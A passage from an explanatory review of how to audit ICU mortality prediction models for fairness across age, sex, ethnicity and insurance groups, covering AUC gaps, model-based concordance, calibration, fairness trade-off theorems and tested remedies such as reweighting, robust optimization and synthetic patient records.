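| Halved | Unchanged | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Unchanged | Halved | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Halved | Halved | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The second and third populations have the same low AUC for different reasons. In the second, the model is still correct, but the patients are more alike. In the third, the model overstates how much patients differ, as shown by the gap of 0.099 between the two figures.

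Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) found both situations in real data, as reported in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. They developed a model of death within six months of a brain injury and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. The AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.68 in one study and to 0.69 in another. The model-based concordance was 0.69 in the first study, so a narrower spread of risk explained nearly all of the fall. It was 0.74 in the second study, where the model fitted poorly.

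Equal AUCs can also hide a problem. In a simulation, the new patients' risks varied more but the predictors had weaker effects, and the AUC stayed at 0.92. The model-based concordance was 0.96, so a correct model would have done better. An audit that only compares AUCs would miss a group the model serves badly in this way.

The comparison uses the size of the predicted risks, so the differences between them have to be right within the group. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the comparison can miss an error that multiplies everyone's predicted odds of death by the same amount, since this hardly changes either curve. An auditor should therefore also check that the average predicted risk matches the observed death rate. The comparison also cannot detect missing information. In the group where staff tested only half the patients, the observed AUC and the model-based concordance would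 both be 0.78.

The observed AUC is also very uncertain in small groups. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) proposed a steadier estimate in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*. They first adjust the predicted risks to fit each group's observed deaths, while pulling the adjustments towards the average for all groups. They then compute the model-based concordance from the adjusted risks.

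In a simulation of 40 groups, each with 200 patients and typically about 31 deaths, this method reduced the typical error from 0.047 for the ordinary AUC to 0.028. However, its estimates were too high for the groups whose patients the model ranked least accurately. One group with a true AUC of 0.664 had an average estimate of 0.715. The method also relies on the assumption that the groups vary around a common average, and an audit with only five ethnic groups provides little evidence of how much they vary. It should not replace the ordinary AUC when the aim is to find a badly served group.

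### Reweighting groups to a common case mix

Another test is whether the gap disappears when the groups have the same mix of patients. Pfohl and colleagues train a second model to estimate the chance that a patient belongs to a given group, based on the patient's measurements. They then weight everyone in the test set by that chance, so a patient with a 30% chance of being in the group counts three times as much as one with a 10% chance. To compute the AUC, they weight each pair of patients by the product of the two patients' weights.

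The auditor weights the whole population to resemble the group's mix of measurements, then compares the weighted AUC with the group's own AUC. If the two match, the mix of measurements can explain the group's gap from the overall AUC. If they differ, patients with similar measurements have different outcomes or receive different predictions depending on their group. Weighting the whole population to resemble a small group is safer than the reverse, which can give a few unusual patients very large weights.

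This test requires groups whose measurements overlap. In an audit by age band, if age is among the measurements, the second model can identify each patient's band perfectly, and the weighted population is the same as the group. The two AUCs then match automatically, so the match is uninformative. An auditor would have to leave age out of the second model and accept that any remaining difference may be an effect of age. For the same reason, an audit by ethnicity should leave the ethnicity field out of the second model.

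A match also doesn't prove that the mortality model is good. Pfohl and colleagues show that, under covariate shift, even a very poor model produces a match if it does not use group membership. For example, the model may have learned little about a kind of patient who is common in one group and rare in the others. The reweighted population also contains more of these patients, so its AUC will be low too.

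One can instead weight by the predicted risk, which tests whether patients with the same score die equally often in the group and in the population. If they do, the different distribution of scores explains the gap. But poorly fitted models can also pass this test.

### Comparing insurance groups within age bands

A correlation between age and insurance can create a large AUC gap even if insurance itself has no effect on risk. Suppose that 80% of publicly insured patients and 30% of privately insured patients are old, and that patients in each age group have the same risks as in the worked example. Within each age group, the AUC is the same for both kinds of insurance. Across all ages, it is 0.71 for publicly insured patients and 0.86 for privately insured patients, with death rates of 15.0% and 8.7% respectively.

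An auditor can test for this by computing the AUC for each type of insurance within each age band. In this example, the gap of 0.15 would disappear. Age probably explains SOFA-2's low AUC for Medicare patients in this way, and it could also explain any insurance gap in Meng and colleagues' cohort.

This comparison assumes that patients within each age band are similar in age, and that insurance is not a proxy for some other difference between patients. People under 65 can qualify for Medicare through disability, so comparing them with privately insured people of the same age partly compares disabled with non-disabled people. Each age band would also contain too few deaths. Only 190 Medicaid patients died in the whole cohort, about 38 of them in the test set, so splitting the test set into four bands would leave about ten deaths in each. Cross-validation would let the comparison use all 190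 deaths.

Age does not explain every gap in AUC between insurance groups. In Adisa's readmission study, the AUC was slightly lower for Medicaid patients, but it hardly varied with age. The Medicaid difference is uncertain, but differences in AUC by age are unlikely to explain it.

Röösli and colleagues attributed the benchmark LSTM's lower AUCs among Medicaid and Black patients to the model itself, because death rates in those groups were similar to or lower than those in the comparison groups. That rules out a higher death rate as the cause, but when two groups have equal death rates, the spread of risk among their patients can still be very different.

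### Fitting a model for the group alone

If a model trained only on one group ranks that group's patients better than the shared model does, the shared model was not using some of the available information. If the group-specific model does no better, the records may contain too little information to improve the ranking, or the patients' risks may be too similar.

Nieboer and colleagues applied this idea to the two brain-injury studies where the AUC had fallen to 0.68 and 0.69. When they refitted the model to each study's patients, the first AUC stayed at 0.68 and the second rose to 0.74. This agrees with the model-based concordance, which had indicated that patients in the first study had similar risks and that the model fit poorly in the second.

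Their model had only three predictors, and they measured the refitted AUC on the same patients used for refitting, so it is an optimistic upper limit. Refitting a neural network with 164 inputs requires separate test patients and far more training data. Meng and colleagues' training set contains about 750 Asian patients, of whom about 62 died. A network trained only on these 750 patients would probably do worse than the shared model, and that would be weak evidence about the cause of any gap. Fitting a simpler model with a few inputs, once to everyone and once to the group, would give a fairer comparison.

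Separate models can still help some small groups if there is enough data. In Pfohl and colleagues' census experiments, the income model's probabilities were wrong for the smallest group, a combined "Other" category of 8,910 people. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs did not correct them, but training a separate model for each group did.

The oldest patients are the best candidates for this test. The top age band in Meng and colleagues' study should have about 6,500 training patients and between 480 and 960 deaths. Few models are designed for such patients. *Prognosticating the outcome of intensive care in older patients* found only five original studies in ten years that had built one for ICU patients aged 80 or over. That count excludes studies based on databases, studies limited to particular diseases and the reviewers' own work. If a model trained only on the oldest band had the same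 AUC in that band as the shared model, developers would have good reason to look for new information about older patients before trying another architecture.

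## What AUC leaves out: missed deaths, false alarms and wrong probabilities

Hospital staff can respond to every patient whose mortality score is above a threshold, or they can weigh the predicted probability with everything else they know. AUC doesn't measure how well the model works for either use, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two groups can therefore have equal AUCs even when the model misses more deaths in one group, raises more false alarms there, or gives its patients probabilities that are far too low.

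### Equal AUCs with unequal decisions

Suppose groups A and B each contain seven patients with matching illnesses and outcomes, but the model gives every patient in B half the score of the matching patient in A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of patients who died | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Scores of survivors | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Group AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
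| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.35 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| False-positive rate at 0.35 | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| Deaths predicted (sum of scores) | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| Deaths observed | 3 | 3 |

Halving group B's scores leaves their order unchanged, so the group's AUC stays at 0.92, but the model now misses two of the group's three deaths. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Cross-group AUCs would reveal the low scores in B, but they would not reveal the error if the model halved everyone's scores.

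A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each death found, compared with about two at a threshold of 35%. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed their ovarian cancer model with clinicians from several countries, the thresholds the clinicians considered reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. An auditor without an agreed threshold can report each group's sensitivity and false-positive rate across such a range.

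Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one figure. For a threshold t,

net benefit = (deaths flagged / patients) − (survivors flagged / patients) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 0.35, the net benefit is 0.35 in group A and 0.14 in group B. Per 100 patients, the model is as useful as one that finds 35 deaths in A, or 14 in B, with no false alarms. A group's net benefit can be no higher than its death rate, so net benefit is hard to compare between groups with different death rates.

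### Checking the probabilities in each group

The standardized mortality ratio measures calibration in the large. It is 3/2.9 = 1.03 in group A and 3/1.45 = 2.07 in group B, so about twice as many patients die in B as the model predicts. An auditor has to compute the ratio for each group, because an overestimate in one group can cancel an underestimate in another in the pooled ratio.

The ratio can be right even when individual probabilities are wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two stricter checks. The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. A calibration curve plots the observed death rate at each level of predicted risk, and a suggested minimum for drawing one is 200 patients who died and 200 who survived. In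 the MIMIC-IV test set of Meng and colleagues, White patients are the only ethnic group with that many expected deaths (385). Black patients have the next most, with 47, so an auditor would have to rely on the ratio and the slope for the other groups.

The same paper gives an example of how much calibration can matter when AUCs are nearly equal. Researchers tested two models of ten-year heart disease risk on two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while a version of the Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the Framingham model 206.

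Good calibration is not enough either. A model that assigned every patient their group's average death rate would be perfectly calibrated within each group, but its AUC in every group would be 0.5.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When two groups have different death rates, a model that is well calibrated in both generally cannot have the same error rates in both. In the previous section's invented example, 4.9% of the young patients and 17.5% of the old patients die, and the model gives every patient the correct probability. At a threshold of 20%, it flags 82% of the deaths and 6% of the survivors among the young, and 71% of the deaths and 45% of the survivors among the old.

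Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of this result. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for patients with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for patients without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal outcome rates or the model predicts perfectly.

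A short calculation shows why. Among 1,000 young patients, 49 die, so a calibrated model's probabilities must add up to 49. The patients who died have an average probability of 33%, which accounts for about 16 of the 49. The other 33 must belong to survivors. For any calibrated model,

m × (1 − x) = (1 − m) × y,

where m is the group's death rate, x is the average probability of the patients who died and y is that of the survivors. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, use this relation to give a simpler proof of the theorem. If x and y are the same in two groups, then m / (1 − m) = y / (1 − x) is also the same, so the death rates must be equal. The exception is a perfect model, where x is 1 and y is 0.

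Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar formula for flagged patients. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who die:

false-positive rate = m / (1 − m) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

She studied COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a tool with the same predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

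The size of the conflict can be calculated from the formula. Suppose half of the flagged patients die in every group and the sensitivity is always 60%. With the death rates in Meng and colleagues' cohort, the false-positive rate would have to be 6.2% for Medicare patients and 3.8% for those with "Other" insurance. White and Black patients have closer death rates, 6.6% and 5.9%, so their false-positive rates would have to be 4.2% and 3.8%. Different death rates therefore cannot explain a large gap in error rates between Black and White patients in that cohort, but they could explain a large gap between age bands.

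Hospitals can avoid part of the conflict by separating the probability from the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that the theorem applies to a single output, and proposes requiring calibrated scores and equal error rates in the classifications made from them. Hospitals can equalize an error rate by using a different threshold for each group. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the outcome rates are 50% and 30%, and lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to match the first group's 26.9%. With separate thresholds, however, two patients with the same risk of death may receive different care because of their group. Staff would also need to know each patient's group, and ethnicity is often unrecorded.

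### Precision-recall area

McDermott and colleagues showed that using the precision-recall area to choose models favours groups with more deaths. The area also changes with the death rate itself. A random ranking has an expected precision-recall area roughly equal to the group's death rate, whereas its expected AUC is always 0.5. If we duplicated each of the four survivors among the seven patients in the first section, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the precision-recall area would fall from 0.76 to 0.64 because there would be twice as many false alarms for each flagged death.

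The share of flagged patients who die is still worth reporting for each group at the threshold a hospital uses, so that staff know how often an alert is correct.

### Five versions of one model on MIMIC-IV

In October 2026, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, published a study that compares AUC with error rates in intensive care. They trained an LSTM on 17,883 stays and tested it on 4,400, in which 494 patients died (11.2%). They compared five configurations, flagging every patient with a score of 0.5 or more:

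- the ordinary model;
- the model without the protected attributes;
- reweighting, which changes how much each patient counts in training;
- temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every prediction by the same number;
- balanced fine-tuning, their own method.

Reweighting kept AUC and accuracy high, and its false-positive rate was close to zero in every group. But its median sensitivity was only about 0.15 to 0.45 across the ethnic groups, compared with about 0.70 to 0.96 for the other configurations, so it missed more than half of the deaths. Accuracy stayed high despite this because most patients survive. A model that flagged nobody would be 88.8% accurate on this test set.

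This result depends heavily on the threshold. Because the reweighted model still ranked patients well, a lower threshold would flag more of the patients who died. Its low sensitivity at 0.5 also doesn't show that its probabilities are wrong. None of the invented young patients has a true risk above 40%, so a perfectly calibrated model would flag none of them at 0.5.

The fine-tuned model's scores, by contrast, are clearly too high to be probabilities. It gave scores of 0.5 or more to 74.7% of the White patients who died and 20.6% of those who survived. Only 29% of these patients, about 782 in total, died, but at least half would have died if the scores were correct probabilities. Al Noman and colleagues don't report calibration by group, so it is unclear from their study which configuration has the most trustworthy probabilities. They acknowledge that a recommendation for hospital use would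 need a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit weights for missed deaths and false alarms.

Balanced fine-tuning freezes the trained LSTM up to its last internal summary of the patient, a list of 128 numbers, and replaces the output layer with a small new network. Al Noman and colleagues train this network on a sample with the same number of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The size of the smallest combination sets that number, and patients are selected without regard to who died. If the smallest combination is as rare in the training data as in the test data, the sample contains only about 1,100 of the 17,883 stays.

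The method lowered the median false-positive rate from about 0.31 to 0.23 for Medicare patients, and from 0.23 to 0.18 for both Medicaid patients and those with "Other" insurance. Sensitivity stayed at about 0.8 or higher in all three groups. But balancing may not have caused the drop in false positives, because the method also replaces the output layer with a larger one. A fairer test would be to train the same new network on an unbalanced sample of the same size.

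### Thirty intersections

The fine-tuned model produced the wide range of AUCs reported earlier for the study's 30 intersections. Across these intersections, which had from 9 to 817 patients each, its sensitivity ranged from 0.333 to 1.000 and its false-positive rate from 0.083 to 0.667. The table shows six of the intersections, all of women. Its counts of flagged deaths and its intervals are calculated from the published figures.

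| Ethnicity | Insurance | Patients | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Medicare | 113 | 17 of 18 | 0.94 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.12 | 0.946 |
| Black | Other | 106 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.77) | 0.19 | 0.774 |
| Other | Medicare | 129 | 22 of 24 | 0.92 (0.74 to 0.98) | 0.37 | 0.829 |
| Other | Other | 117 | 26 of 27 | 0.96 (0.82 to 0.99) | 0.21 | 0.895 |
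| White | Medicare | 680 | 61 of 86 | 0.71 (0.61 to 0.79) | 0.22 | 0.839 |
| White | Other | 543 | 28 of 41 | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.80) | 0.15 | 0.837 |

The paper highlights that sensitivity was 0.94 for Black women with Medicare and 0.40 for Black women with "Other" insurance. The overall figure for Black patients, 0.805, hides this difference. But the 0.40 is based on five deaths. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02, which would rise to 0.11 if the model had flagged one more of those five patients. The 17 intersections with at least five deaths also form 136 pairs, so some differences this large would appear by chance. The AUC difference of 0.17 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. These results are a reason to collect more data on Black women without Medicare, but they don't establish that the model performs worse for them.

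The difference between White patients and those in the "Other" ethnic category is much better supported. Across the four largest intersectional groups in each category, the model flagged 101 of 104 deaths (97%) among "Other" patients and 215 of 292 (74%) among White patients. The false-positive rates were 28% and 21%. "Other" patients also had a higher death rate (17.4% against 10.1%), and applying one threshold to groups with different death rates usually produces this pattern.

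AUC alone would not show this pattern. White women and women of "Other" ethnicity with Medicare have almost the same AUC (0.839 and 0.829), but the model misses 29% of the deaths in one group and 8% in the other.

The "Other" category probably includes many patients with no recorded ethnicity. It makes up 15% of the test set. In Meng and colleagues' cohort, 5% of patients were recorded as "Other" and 11% had no recorded ethnicity. The category's high death rate is also consistent with this.

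False-positive rates are estimated more precisely than sensitivities because far more patients survive than die. The false-positive rate was higher for patients with Medicare than for those with "Other" insurance, among both women and men in both the White and "Other" ethnic categories. When the sexes are pooled, the difference is about three standard errors in each ethnic category. Age is the most likely explanation, but the study does not test it.

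### Missed deaths in a language model's predictions

In December 2025, Zhang, Long and colleagues tested the language model Qwen3-32B on 13,546 MIMIC-IV patients, of whom 1,965 died. Their paper, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, reports the share of deaths the model missed in each group. With the basic prompt, this share differed more by age than by sex.

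| Group | Share of deaths missed |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 59 | 14.3% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% |
| Women | 22.3% |
| Men | 30.6% |
| Black | 19.3% |
| Asian | 24.3% |
| White | 25.1% |
| Other ethnicity | 33.6% |

With this many deaths, the age gap of 18 percentage points and the sex gap of 8 points are too large to be due to chance. The age gap is also the opposite of what different death rates alone would usually cause. If older patients die more often and the probabilities are right, a common threshold tends to catch a larger share of their deaths. The model may therefore underestimate risk in older patients, or their risks may be too similar for it to separate. Checking calibration by age band would help distinguish these explanations.

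Zhang and colleagues then added to the prompt the case of a similar past patient whose outcome the model had predicted wrongly, along with the correct outcome. The gap in missed deaths between Black and White patients fell from 5.8 percentage points to 0.5, almost entirely because the model missed more deaths among Black patients (24.8%, up from 19.3%). The rate for White patients hardly changed. Reporting only the gap would make this look like an improvement.

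The results for the new prompt also contradict each other. The paper reports an overall sensitivity of 0.850, so the model missed 15% of deaths, but it also reports that the model missed about 26% of deaths among both men and women. The overall figure has to lie between the figures for the two sexes, so at least one of these results is wrong. The figures for the basic prompt do not have this problem.

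### Choosing a measure by who is harmed

Roy and colleagues designed their auditing tool, KAISEN, to choose the measure based on the decision the score informs. For each prediction task, they ask who reads the score and when, what that reader does next, and who is harmed by a missed case or a false alarm.

For hospital readmission, a missed case means a patient goes home without the support they need, while a false alarm mainly wastes staff time. Roy and colleagues therefore prioritize the share of cases missed in each group. They choose the same measure for sepsis, where delay can be fatal, but hold the alarm rate fixed because too many alarms lead staff to ignore real ones. For death in hospital they choose calibration, because doctors and families may use the probability itself when they discuss the aims of treatment. If a model systematically overestimates the risk of death for one group,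 its members could receive less treatment, even if the group's AUC is high.

For mortality, however, the choice depends on how the prediction is used, and the same reasoning gives three different answers for the uses described in the first section.

| Use of the mortality prediction | Harmful error | Measure to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for closer monitoring | A low score for a patient who is deteriorating | Sensitivity at the threshold the unit can afford |
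| Discussing the aims of treatment | A high probability for a patient who would survive | Calibration among patients with high predicted risks |
| Comparing hospitals | An average risk that is too low for one group | Ratio of observed to predicted deaths |

Improving one of these measures may not improve another. Roy and colleagues tested two corrections in 48 runs on synthetic patients, comparing insurance groups. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs, but it narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 and widened it in 28. Adding a separate threshold for each group narrowed that gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average, without changing the probabilities. Because the patients were synthetic, these results show how the corrections behave but not how large the gaps are in real hospitals.

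Roy and colleagues also recommend reporting the largest calibration error in any band of predicted risk, because the probabilities can be badly wrong in one band even when the average error is small. In their tests, the largest error averaged 0.34, about five times the average error. Some of that difference must be noise, because the median group had 308 test patients spread over ten bands. The largest of ten noisy errors tends to be too high for the same reason that the minimum AUC tends to be too low.

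## Whether more data or different training closes a gap

Trying a remedy for an AUC gap also tests a guess about its cause. If a model ranks a group's patients badly because the training data contained too few of them, adding more should help. If training favoured the larger groups, giving the small group's patients more weight should help without new data. If the recorded measurements don't distinguish well between patients who will die and those who will survive, neither remedy will work, and only new information about each patient could raise the AUC. In experiments on hospital data so far, neither adding patients nor changing the training has reliably raised group AUCs.

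### Adding patients from other hospitals

Meng and colleagues wrote that unequal representation had little effect on performance, although most patients in their MIMIC-IV cohort were White. Tan and colleagues tested this directly by changing the mix of training patients. For each of 12 eICU hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 of the hospital's own stays and tested it on 400. They then retrained it with 1,000 extra stays from another hospital, or with only those extra stays that came from one ethnic group. As a control, they added 1,000 more stays from the original hospital.

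The extra data often helped some groups and harmed others. At one hospital, adding stays from any source raised a logistic regression's accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it in nearly every case for patients in the "Other" category. Neither the number of patients added from a group nor the rise in its share of the training data predicted whether accuracy would improve for that group. Data from more similar hospitals did not bring larger gains either, when Tan and colleagues measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. Gradient-boosted trees gave much the same results.

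These findings concern accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can change without any change in ranking. In the appendix, the same analysis with group AUCs also shows no significant relationship with the number of patients added, their share or the similarity of the hospitals. At one hospital, the overall AUC rose and the AUC for Black patients fell with every addition. But only 154 of that hospital's 2,107 patients were Black. A test set of 400 would include about 29 of them, and at a death rate of 9%, two or three would die. Every comparison at that hospital depends on those few deaths, so the repeated falls are weak evidence of harm.

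With the LSTM, however, accuracy for Black patients improved more when the added data included more Black patients or a larger share of them, or came from a more similar hospital. Tan and colleagues single out two hospitals where extra data greatly helped this group, but these hospitals have the fewest Black patients, 41 and 42. A test set of 400 would include six or seven Black patients, so one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

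They repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent model lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients, but the urgent data included only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient. The tables that relate these changes to group representation seem to contain an error. The accuracy changes they list for Asian patients match those for Black patients in the main table, and each later group is shifted in the same way. If the main table is correct, the MIMIC-IV correlations compare one group's representation with another group's results.

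### Combining added data with recalibration

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models with isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed death rates without reversing the order of any two patients. They concluded that choosing the right data and then recalibrating generally worked best. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst added source.

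| Group | Recalibrated | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The figures clearly support that conclusion only for White patients. Recalibration lowered the best result for Black patients, and it made the worst result much worse for the "Other" group. One reason may be that the recalibration used 200 patients, most of whom were White and perhaps 18 of whom died.

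The gains from the best source are also overstated, because that source was chosen for having the highest of about a dozen results on the test patients. If the choice of source made no difference and the results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of 12 would still average about +4 and the worst about −4, close to the results for Black patients without recalibration. Chance variation of that size is plausible, since in a test set of 400 with the average share of Black patients, each Black patient accounts for 1.6 points.

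Tan and colleagues explain the gains by what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of patients the model flags and the share who die. If 10% of a group die and the model flags 4%, at least 6% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Sources that reduced this discrepancy for a group tended to raise accuracy for that group. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, and it is weak evidence about ranking. Isotonic regression can't improve the order of patients within a group because it can only create ties, and the AUC formula that Tan and colleagues use gives ties no credit. Recalibration can therefore correct wrong probabilities, but an auditor should not expect it to close an AUC gap.

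### Putting more weight on the errors

Adversarially reweighted learning, the training method for which Lahoti and colleagues used the three summary AUCs, tries to help badly served groups without knowing who belongs to them. It trains two models in alternation:

1. The first model, called the learner, predicts the outcome from each person's features.
2. The second model, called the adversary, receives the same features and the true outcome. It gives each person a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers in regions where the learner makes large errors.
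3. The method converts these numbers into training weights.
4. The learner updates itself to reduce its weighted errors, the adversary updates itself to increase them, and the cycle repeats.

With n people, the weight of person i is

weight(i) = 1 + n × f(i) / (sum of all the f values),

where f(i) is the adversary's number. If four people have values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 in the formula ensures that nobody drops out of the training.

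The adversary never sees race or sex, so the method can help a group only if the group's errors cluster in a recognisable region of the data. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results with a simple linear adversary. A more flexible one can single out individuals with unusual outcomes that no model could have predicted. The table compares ordinary training with Lahoti and colleagues' method and MinDiff, an older method that penalises differences between groups.

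| Data | Training | Overall AUC | Minimum AUC | Smallest-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| | MinDiff | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Bar exam | Ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| | MinDiff | 0.826 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Rearrest | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
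| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |
| | MinDiff | 0.730 | 0.645 | 0.748 |

The largest gain, 0.067 for the smallest group in the income data, may have more to do with rare outcomes than with race or sex. When Lahoti and colleagues used fixed weights based on how common each group was, the AUC for the smallest group was 0.883. When they based the weights on both group and outcome, it rose to 0.932, close to the 0.942 reached with the adversary. The adversary also learned to give high weights to people with high incomes, who make up 23% of the data, even when the learner classified them correctly.

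Mortality data pose a harder problem for this method. Lahoti and colleagues found that its benefits shrink when outcomes in the training data are wrong, because the adversary can't distinguish a wrong label from the learner's own error. Hospitals rarely record a death wrongly, but a death that nobody could have predicted from the measurements has the same effect on training. If such deaths are common among the oldest patients, the adversary may put more weight on these patients without helping the learner predict their outcomes.

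*Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 paper that proposes a different remedy, later tested the method on in-hospital mortality in MIMIC-III. The method's AUC was 0.528, compared with 0.603 for the ordinary model. It did well on the paper's fairness measure, the ratio between groups in how often the model predicts death, scoring 0.954 (1 is perfect equality). But a model that flags patients at random would also score close to 1. The ordinary model's AUC was far below the 0.86 that the benchmark LSTM had reached on the same database, so this discouraging result is weak evidence of how the method would affect a good model.

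### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who know the group labels can aim directly at the group with the worst results. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested several ways of doing so on 212,140 Stanford hospital patients, 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,680 from eICU. They compared ordinary training on everyone with four alternatives:

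- a separate model for each group;
- training batches with equal numbers from each group;
- choosing settings by the worst group's result on validation patients, instead of the average result;
- distributionally robust optimization, which increases the weight of whichever groups currently have the worst results as training proceeds.

Robust optimization usually measures how well a model does on each group by its loss, the average penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Groups with higher death rates, such as the oldest patients, tend to have higher losses even under a good model, so the method could concentrate on them for that reason alone. Pfohl and colleagues therefore also tried versions that adjust for the death rate or use each group's AUC instead of its loss.

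In both intensive care databases, ordinary training on all patients gave the best results overall, for the worst group and for each group separately. On the Stanford data, the alternatives brought a few small gains. Choosing model settings by the worst group's AUC raised the AUC by 0.013 for patients in the "Other" ethnic category and by 0.007 for women. However, it did not raise the worst group's AUC, and it made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall. Training on batches with equal numbers of patients from each group improved calibration for Black patients. Robust optimization across age bands lowered the AUC, especially for younger patients, and the version that directly targeted AUC lowered it most.

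The age and sex gaps in the Stanford results remained after these attempts. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 and 0.73 for those aged 75 to 89. This adds evidence from outside Boston that older patients are harder to rank, although most of the Stanford patients were not in intensive care. The AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. Many of the younger women were probably in hospital to give birth, at very low risk of death, which would make women as a group easier to rank, and training can't remove a difference of that kind.

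Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving on ordinary training may require more data or less noisy data. Their experiments are good evidence that fitting the large groups did not make the models perform worse on small ones. If it had, separate models or extra weight for the small groups should have helped more often. The evidence is weaker for the smallest groups, where a separate model has very little training data and the test results vary widely.

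### Adding synthetic patients

Repeating a small group's records gives it more influence but adds no information. Lahoti and colleagues increased the share of women in their income data by repeating women's records and dropping men's. The ordinary model's AUC for women fell because the training set now contained fewer distinct people.

*Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025) presents FairPlay, a method that adds synthetic patient records to the training data. FairPlay trains a language model on sequences of diagnoses and laboratory results, each labelled with the patient's group and outcome. The language model then generates synthetic records for each combination of group and outcome, such as Black patients who died, until every combination has as many records as the largest. Developers train their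 usual prediction model on the real and synthetic records together and test it on real patients.

Theodorou and colleagues judged the results by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who died. When they balanced only the outcomes, the average F1 across five types of model rose from 0.376 to 0.457 on eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 on MIMIC-IV. When they also balanced the groups, F1 rose in every group. The ratio of minority to majority F1 for age groups on eICU rose from 0.772 to 1.038, nearly eliminating the difference. The ratio changed much less on MIMIC-IV, from 1.217 to 1.197 for race and from 0.907 to 0.923 for insurance.

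However, Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that FairPlay only maintained the AUC, which suggests that most of the gain in F1 came from higher risk scores and not from better ranking. About 9% of the eICU patients died, and balancing raises that share to half. A model that learned the balanced data perfectly would give a patient with a 10% risk of death a score just over 50%, enough to cross the usual threshold. In support of this explanation, a random forest's F1 on eICU rose from 0.272 to 0.487 both with FairPlay and when the researchers simply discarded survivors until the outcomes were balanced. Discarding survivors failed badly on MIMIC-IV, so the two approaches are not equivalent in general.

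A fair test would lower the original model's threshold until it flagged as many patients as the FairPlay version, then compare the two in each group. The FairPlay model's probabilities would also need recalibrating before being shared with a family, because training on balanced outcomes makes them far too high. FairPlay does little for an AUC gap, because its language model learned from the same records as the prediction model and can't supply a measurement that the hospital never took.

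### Effects on groups that nobody targeted

A remedy aimed at one attribute can change the results for another. In *Single-axis fairness interventions produce asymmetric cross-axis effects in clinical prediction*, Yoon and Kwak (2026) tested remedies for race and gender separately on mortality prediction in MIMIC-IV. *Beyond Demographic Balance* reports that targeting one attribute affected the other, and that whether a remedy looked helpful depended on the metric.

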